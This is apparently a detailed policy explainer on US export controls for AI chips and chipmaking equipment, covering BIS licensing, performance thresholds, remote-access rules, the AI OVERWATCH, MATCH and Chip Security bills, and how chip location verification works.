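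Opponents of an agreement can also exploit uncertainty. During the test ban debates, some argued that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and the science couldn't settle how much of that risk a government should accept. Better measurements can likewise narrow the argument about AI, but they won't settle how much risk to accept.

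### Does either government want an agreement?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says China has already rejected slowing down. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, favors more dialogue. The Associated Press reports both views in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he didn't know whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too.

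Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects to gain a lasting advantage has little reason to let its rival monitor it, and Trump's remarks about America's lead suggest he expects one. If he and his successors keep that view, the research may never support a treaty.

Still, Sacks and Vance both oppose slowing down partly because they doubt China would comply. Better verification tools could weaken that reason, though they wouldn't give either country a motive to agree. The lack of political will is therefore a weak argument against spending $110 million on research, but a much stronger one against building monitoring equipment for every large data center. It would be sensible to fund the test cluster and the contest between teams first, and to wait to fund a full-scale data center until a small one has withstood a serious attempt at cheating.

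## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent, which a verified agreement would need. A company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese buyer needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if the chip has never been in the United States. The controls limit how much compute Chinese developers can buy and, since November 2026, how much they can rent, but they set no safety rules for developers in either country.

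### From the rule to the shipment

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, on which advanced AI chips have the number 3A090 and the computers that contain them 4A090. A seller first works out whether its chip meets the technical thresholds for those numbers, then looks at where the chip is going and who will receive it. Since November 2023 the buyer's headquarters has mattered as well as the destination. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licensed seller just as its parent in Shanghai does. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS restated this in guidance because companies had become unsure whether it still applied. (D:5 is the BIS label for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.)

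If the sale needs a license, the seller applies to BIS. The Commerce Department sends applications for AI chips to the departments of State, Energy and War, which have 30 days to respond, and Trump decides if officials can't agree, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). In fiscal 2023 BIS took 38 days on average and refused 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The refusal rate is weak evidence of how strict the chip rules are, because it covers every kind of controlled good and companies have little reason to apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

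The license review policy matters more than the thresholds. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a license unless the applicant makes an unusually good case, while case-by-case review gives the applicant a real chance. The government can therefore open a market by changing the review policy without changing any threshold, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss many of them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the Foreign Direct Product Rule can cover a product made entirely abroad if it relies on an American design, American software or American-designed equipment. Advanced chip factories all use some American technology, so BIS can regulate chips that Chinese companies design and order from Taiwan as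 well as those that Nvidia sells.

The Entity List names organizations that may need a license even for goods that other buyers can get without one. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia on November 23, 2026. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. The list restricts only organizations that BIS has identified, so a new front company can keep buying until someone identifies it. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is separate, and a company on it may still receive a license to buy chips.

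After delivery, US officials may carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and are being used as promised. They need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a company's government prevents a check, BIS automatically considers putting the company on the Entity List or on a list of buyers it can't vouch for, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). An inspector can count the chips in a room, but finding out what they are computing would take verification tools that are still in development.

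### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of those operations.

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. If the results for different bit lengths still differ, BIS uses the highest one. Nvidia's data sheets often list speeds twice as high as the ones BIS uses, because Nvidia assumes half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

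The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without that shortcut, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The same calculation for Nvidia's H20 and for the B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, gives very different results:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Main BIS threshold (4,800) | Threshold for a flat ban in the June 2026 AI OVERWATCH text (21,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
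| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Below | Below |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Above | Below |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Above | Above |

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without this measure, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each stayed under 4,800 and let the customer wire them together. Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* describes the two tiers. The upper tier covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. The lower tier covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

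The H20 misses the lower tier by 32 points of TPP, and its density, about 2.9, is also just low enough to stay outside it. Nvidia deliberately designed the chip to stay below these thresholds for the Chinese market after BIS published them.

TPP measures only arithmetic. The H20 does less than a sixth as much arithmetic as the H200, but it can read data from its memory at 4 terabytes a second, against 4.8 for the H200. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast the chip can run the model. The H20 is therefore much better at running models than its TPP suggests. It may also be useful for reinforcement learning, since much of that work is writing answers.

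### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls, issued on October 7, 2022, restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its products and kept selling them in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection speed test with limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The new limits covered the slowed chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

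BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and put controls on the weights of some models. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another eighteen months.

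US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip was even less predictable in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip in China, although the chip was still under the published thresholds. On July 14 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licenses. By early August they had issued none, and a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail said the licensing bureau was losing staff and had its longest backlog in more than three decades. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they were allowed to sell in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials objected to negotiating over national security in exchange for trade concessions or revenue.

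In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. TSMC would make the chips and send them to the United States for inspection. The government would collect the 25% there as an import duty before the chips went on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips would go through the United States first.

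The rule behind these sales appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, under several conditions:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- The sales must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
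- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely.

US officials can easily check compliance with the volume cap from sales records, but the screening condition depends on what a Chinese company does inside its own data centers, which they can do little to monitor.

### What the license records showed

Export license records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets the responsible committees publish them when secrecy would be against the national interest. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this provision on November 19, 2026. Chip companies had asked to send 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). By May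 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications.

If all of these chips were H200s and ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.1 × 10^28 operations, enough for 110 training runs at the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

About 31% of the approved chips were meant for four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The order sizes reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) look like the result of a cap. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent and a similar number to ByteDance, while AMD could sell 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi and similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

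The records listed these approved orders as "not shipped", though. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. So probably far fewer chips had arrived by late 2026 than had been approved, but no public record gives the number.

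License files list the seller, the chip, the quantity and the intended user, which is more detail than anyone publishes about chip sales within the United States. Outsiders can use them to ask why BIS approved a particular buyer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, used them to question whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

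License files begin with what an applicant chose to tell the government. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast says are fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through the two companies, only that it would be a serious concern if it had. The names on the applications were not enough to show who would end up with the chips, and a license file cannot show what a buyer trains on them.

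### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy restricted chips could often rent them. A data center in Malaysia, for example, would buy the chips legally and a company in China would use them over the internet. Under BIS guidance, selling computing power was not an export because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as this business grew.

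The new rule, effective November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of compute. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that such companies can use there. The limit equals about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export without a license, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

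At full speed on 16-bit numbers, a cluster at the limit performs 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years, and one of 10^25 would take about five months. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese developer from training a frontier model at one rented site in a reasonable time, but it still allows serious work.

Several clauses deal with obvious ways around the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers networked to share work as a unified whole count as one. A data center that bought its chips for a permitted purpose needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. One that was already serving them has until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

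A Chinese company could apparently still rent just under the limit at each of several unlinked sites. This would make a single large training run harder, because it needs fast connections between chips. The lack of links would matter less for running a finished model or generating the answers used in reinforcement learning.

The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will be passed on. American-owned recipients in these countries are exempt if the seller reports the shipments to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

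These requirements should give BIS a better picture of who uses American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a violation. The records and monthly reports would be a partial version of the chip register that verification researchers want, but they would cover only some countries and be kept mostly by companies.

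The rule quickly affected some deals. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips. TSMC and Samsung also paused some shipments to Chinese customers because another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad without a license.

### Can BIS regulate rented compute?

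BIS may not have the legal authority for everything in the new rule. Congress gave it power over exports of goods, software and technology, but BIS is trying to regulate a service by treating a change in how a data center uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which seems to conflict with its earlier guidance. A data center operator facing a penalty would have a decent argument in court.

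That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by a large majority in January 2026 but has not become law. It would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access itself if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The November rule is more specific, with a numerical limit and a deadline, but it has a weaker legal basis and any administration can withdraw it. The act would settle whether the department has authority over remote access but would not require it to use that authority, so the two would work better together than either would alone.

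### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some of these decisions away from the administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill gained support in November. The White House has not endorsed it but contributed provisions on overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

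The fullest public version is a June amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), which divides chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every license to send "restricted" chips to companies from China and other countries of concern. These are mainly chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, which would include Blackwell chips but not the H200. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, would fall just below the threshold. The threshold drops to 4,800 for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, so Nvidia couldn't avoid the restriction by designing a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,000.

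"Covered" chips are a wider group that includes the H200 and, because the definition also takes in chips with fast memory, the H20. The amendment would cancel all existing licenses to sell these chips to China, then block new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy would have to assess, among other things, whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. The claim that it would is the main factual claim behind the H200 sales, which the administration allowed without publishing such an assessment.

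After that, BIS could license covered chips one sale at a time. It would have to send the committees each application 30 days before approving it, along with the buyer's name, the quantity, the conditions and a certification that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services. Press reports often compare this to congressional review of arms sales. To stop a sale, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution, which the president could veto, so opponents would usually need two thirds of both chambers. The committees would also see the license files before the sale instead of months afterward, which would be the more useful effect. With 21 approved applications in about five months, the workload would be manageable.

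The amendment would also loosen controls on American companies that met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States. They could send covered chips to their own data centers in most other countries without a license.

Accounts differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) described the January version as a ban of at least two years. Lau and colleagues call the revised bill's ban permanent, while Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland, reporting on the version that negotiators settled on in early December, puts it at "at least 18 months". The ban in the June amendment has no end date, but starting 24 months after the strategy report, BIS could change the technical definition of a restricted chip if a majority of an interagency committee approved. A chip could then leave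 the banned group without Congress repealing the ban. The permanent and 18-month descriptions could both be right if the negotiators kept this arrangement and shortened the wait to 18 months.

The final wording was not yet public as of December 5, so this account is a guess. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the last round and that the final version would restrict remote access, but she does not mention the 30-day review, which may not have survived. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the measure in the NDAA, along with the Chip Security Act on chip tracking and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still have to pass the NDAA, and Trump has to sign it. Trump has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he is unlikely to veto the NDAA over that part.

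Critics say the three bills would add costs and uncertainty and push foreign customers toward other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. The comparison applies better to broad license requirements, which also burden friendly buyers, than to a ban on selling the best chips to China. The US already bars sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly prevent this president or the next from changing that policy without Congress.

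## How would controls on chipmaking equipment and chip tracking work?

Limits on selling AI chips to China matter less if Chinese factories can make good chips themselves or if smugglers can bring in American ones. Two other bills bound for the NDAA address these problems. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced AI chips after export. The final wording of both bills was not public as of December 5, and the earlier House and Senate texts of the MATCH Act differ in several places.

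### Why a few machines matter so much

A chip factory, or fab, needs many kinds of machine, and very few companies make the ones that are hardest to build. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and Nikon of Japan makes some comparable machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the main suppliers of deposition tools, which add thin layers of material, and etching tools, which cut patterns into them. The Dutch, Japanese and US governments can therefore restrict most of the equipment an advanced fab needs.

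China can't yet replace the best of these machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April that China had no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion scanners for volume production, and that nobody had confirmed a fab was using the leading Chinese candidate. Chinese suppliers are doing better with other tools. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

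### What a DUV immersion scanner does

The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China since 2019. The argument in Congress is about the next best kind, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon. It works like this:

1. The fab coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film.
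2. The scanner shines laser light through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and focuses it through the water onto the film.
3. The mask and the wafer slide past the light in opposite directions until the machine has printed one patch of the wafer. The wafer then moves along for the next patch.
4. The fab develops the film like a photograph. Etching tools cut away the material that the film no longer protects, and deposition tools add new material.
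5. The fab repeats all this for dozens of layers, each of which has to line up with the ones below to within a few nanometers.

The narrowest line that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on how well the fab runs the process. The wavelength of the laser is 193 nanometers. The water raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, and a very good fab can get k down to about 0.28, so the limit is about 40 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and current EUV machines can print lines about a third as wide.

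A fab can get past the 40-nanometer limit by splitting a dense pattern between several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, does this to make AI processors for Huawei. The extra exposures take time, and each one can ruin the chip. If a process that normally yields 80% good chips needed 70 more steps, and each step spoiled 1% of the chips, the yield would fall to about 40% (0.8 × 0.99^70). Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put real yields at about 40% for advanced chips made this way and about 80% normally. At 40%, a fab needs twice as many wafers as at 80% to make the same number of working chips.

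### Why servicing matters

A scanner that drifts by a few nanometers can spoil every wafer it processes, so fabs depend on the manufacturer to recalibrate it, replace worn parts and update its software. ASML's support also improves the performance of machines already in use, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on new sales wouldn't affect these machines, but controls on servicing and spare parts would. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers aren't allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are.

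Unequal rules on sales also help foreign suppliers take business that American suppliers have lost. A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X that opposes the act.

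### The MATCH Act: tools and companies

The bill would restrict some tools throughout China and certain companies' access to nearly all tools. The fullest recent text, a Senate amendment of July 13 printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would create a presumption of denial for sending listed tools anywhere in China. The list includes all DUV immersion scanners, some deposition tools, and the tools that make vertical connections through a chip, which manufacturers need to stack the fast memory used with AI processors. Fabs that foreign companies already run in China would be exempt.

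Officials could add a tool to the list if, on the day the act became law, China didn't make enough good versions of it to meet 75% of demand in China and the other countries of concern. A version would be good enough if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as happy to use it as the market leader's product. This is a sensible test of whether a control will work, since blocking a tool that China makes well mostly costs the foreign supplier a sale. But the test wouldn't account for Chinese progress after the act became law.

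The restrictions on companies would apply by name to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including all of their facilities, subsidiaries and affiliates. They would also cover any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for an older fab and later moving it to an advanced one. Under the Entity List, officials have to judge each subsidiary separately, and they can still grant a license.

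The July text also covers Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, so it would cut off their supply of foreign parts. This could slow China's efforts to build its own scanners.

### What happens if allies don't align

The Netherlands and Japan would have a fixed period to adopt matching controls:

| | House committee text, April 2026 | Senate amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the tools and fabs | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
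| Deadline for allied controls | 240 days | 150 days, plus one possible waiver of up to 90 |
| Cryogenic etching tools, which cut at very low temperatures | Dropped from the list | Still on the list |

The 90-day figure comes from the committee's draft, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). With the full waiver, the Senate's deadline would also be 240 days. If Trump signed the NDAA at the end of December, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027 and the 240 days at the end of August. Chinese fabs would have a strong reason to stockpile machines and parts in the meantime. The Senate text requires officials who use the waiver to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

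If an ally didn't act in time, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to that country's machines under a broader version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A foreign machine would come under US jurisdiction if it had any American content, or contained a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. That probably covers every modern scanner.

The current rules are narrower. During Trump's first term, US officials wanted to stop ASML from sending an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but the machine had too little American content for them to block the sale. According to Amuse on X, the officials instead showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export license lapse.

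Under the Senate text, though, the Commerce Department would not have to impose the controls until it certified that the ally had not aligned its own controls with those of the US, that diplomacy was exhausted and that further delay would harm national security. An administration that didn't want a fight with the Netherlands could put off certifying by saying that talks were still going well. It would miss a legal deadline, but the text specifies no consequence. The Dutch trade minister has already said that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask the administration not to enforce it.

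The final version also seems softer on servicing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that companies will need US permission to service restricted tools, whereas earlier provisions would have banned servicing. But the July text already provided for licenses, with a presumption of denial, so little has changed if the final text keeps that presumption. If it allows case-by-case review instead, how strict the rule is in practice will depend heavily on who runs BIS.

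BIS could also use servicing licenses to require toolmakers to report which machines they had worked on and where. These reports would help BIS detect whether a scanner sold to an older fab had been moved to an advanced one.

### The objections from allies

A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial controls are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany and the European Union have also objected. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. The dispute is partly about money. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year,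 down from 29.1% in 2025.

Supporters reply that allies have had plenty of time to match US controls. The United States often adopted stricter rules first and waited for the Netherlands and Japan to follow. ChinaTalk reports that Congress thinks this grace period is over. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, describes it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls.

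Europeans also complain of a double standard, because the US government wants to block Dutch machines while it lets American companies sell some AI chips to China. The complaint is fair for policy in 2026, since the administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 such chips. It would be weaker if the AI OVERWATCH Act became law in the same package.

Amuse on X argues instead that a fixed deadline would weaken Trump as a negotiator. Suppose Jetten offered to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced fabs in return for case-by-case licenses for older scanners. That might hurt China's AI chip production sooner than a broad ban would, but the bill might not let Trump accept it. The argument is reasonable if the president wants tighter controls. However, ChinaTalk notes that as of June the government had not substantively updated its chip and equipment controls since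 December 2024. The bill's sponsors want to take the decision away from administrations that might trade the controls for something else.

### Faster substitution and older chips

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse Chinese scanner, so new Chinese suppliers miss out on the orders and feedback they need to improve. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. A lithography expert cited by Hindustan Times says that if servicing ended, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local engineers, take over the machines and dismantle them to learn how they work.

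On the other hand, Chinese equipment suppliers more than doubled their share of the home market while fabs could still buy most foreign tools, so the effort to replace those tools doesn't depend on the MATCH Act. The bill would bring Chinese suppliers more customers but also cut them off from foreign parts. It would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips for some years and leave its equipment industry stronger after that. The bill will therefore appeal more to people who think the next few years of AI development are unusually important than to people focused on 2040.

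The bill would also affect products unrelated to AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. But an immersion scanner bought for 28-nanometer chips can also make much more advanced ones through repeated exposures, so an exemption for older chips would have to depend on what each fab was doing. Governments would need inspections or service records to check that.

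### How location verification works

Chip tracking is meant to detect American chips that leave the factory legally and then end up in China. A tracking device could be attached to the crate, but smugglers can remove it. Location verification uses the chip itself. The time it takes to respond to a signal from a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

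(round-trip time in milliseconds / 2) × 200 km.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take indirect routes and the chip and network equipment need time to respond.

Someone hiding a chip's location might use a faster connection than fiber. Radio signals and lasers between satellites travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server, whatever connection it uses. That limit is still tight enough to be useful in some places. Singapore is more than 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds isn't in Hainan or mainland China.

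Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was outside China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fiber. Anyone checking chips near a border would need servers very close to the data centers. Using several servers can also narrow down the location, because each response time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip has to be inside all of the circles.

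Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it has been moved. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia takes 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, it could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes parts of southern China, but the connection may also be badly routed.

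The method has other limits. If someone extracts the secret key from a chip, another device in Singapore can answer while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet doesn't answer, and the cause could be theft, a repair or a power cut. The method also doesn't show who owns the chip, what it is computing or whether a customer in China is using it remotely.

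### What the Chip Security Act would require

An August 2025 version of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have given the Commerce Department a year to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using technology already feasible at enactment. The requirement would also have covered re-exports from one foreign country to another, so it could have applied to some chips already abroad.

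The bill now seems to allow other methods. Eastland describes the final version as requiring a location tracking or "inventory monitoring" mechanism that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as possible methods under the draft. These methods differ greatly in value. A signed statement from the buyer adds little to what BIS already gets with a license application, so the department's choice of method will probably matter more than the act itself.

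The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could do what the bill required. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

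### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A later announcement by Nvidia makes Foster's account much easier to believe. On November 30, the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI to install Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in 2025. The software identifies and locates a customer's chips so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

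That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. The figure covers only the number of chips with the software, not how accurately the software locates them or how well it resists tampering. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers would face.

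Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that chip tracking is infeasible, but critics who call it untested are still partly right. Honest cloud companies can easily install the software. The harder test is whether a smuggler with physical control of the chips could make them report a false location. In a sensible trial, organizers would give a red team several hundred chips and a few months, then publish how many chips the team moved undetected and how many legitimately located chips the system wrongly flagged.

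Customers may also be reluctant to buy chips that report to American auditors, and some will suspect that the same mechanism could spy on their work or shut the chips down. Location verification needs neither ability, since the chip only has to sign a random number. Publishing the design would let outside experts check this. Supporters also argue that tracking could make American chips easier to buy. The August 2025 text suggests that tracking would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, but BIS would still have to loosen its rules for buyers who accepted it.

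### What tracking would add to licensing

A license file records who a buyer claimed to be and where the chips were supposed to go. Tracking would provide evidence of where they went. Two companies named in Nvidia's license applications had empty offices, which reporters discovered only by visiting the addresses. If location checks never placed licensed chips near an address like that, BIS would know within days that something was wrong.

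Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips and secretly sends 500 of them to China. An inspector who visits once and looks for 20 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 64% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^20). With daily location checks, all 500 would fail to respond or respond too slowly. If one in a thousand of the remaining chips is also offline on a typical day, BIS would see about 510 failed checks instead of the expected 10, and could send an inspector straight to the site.

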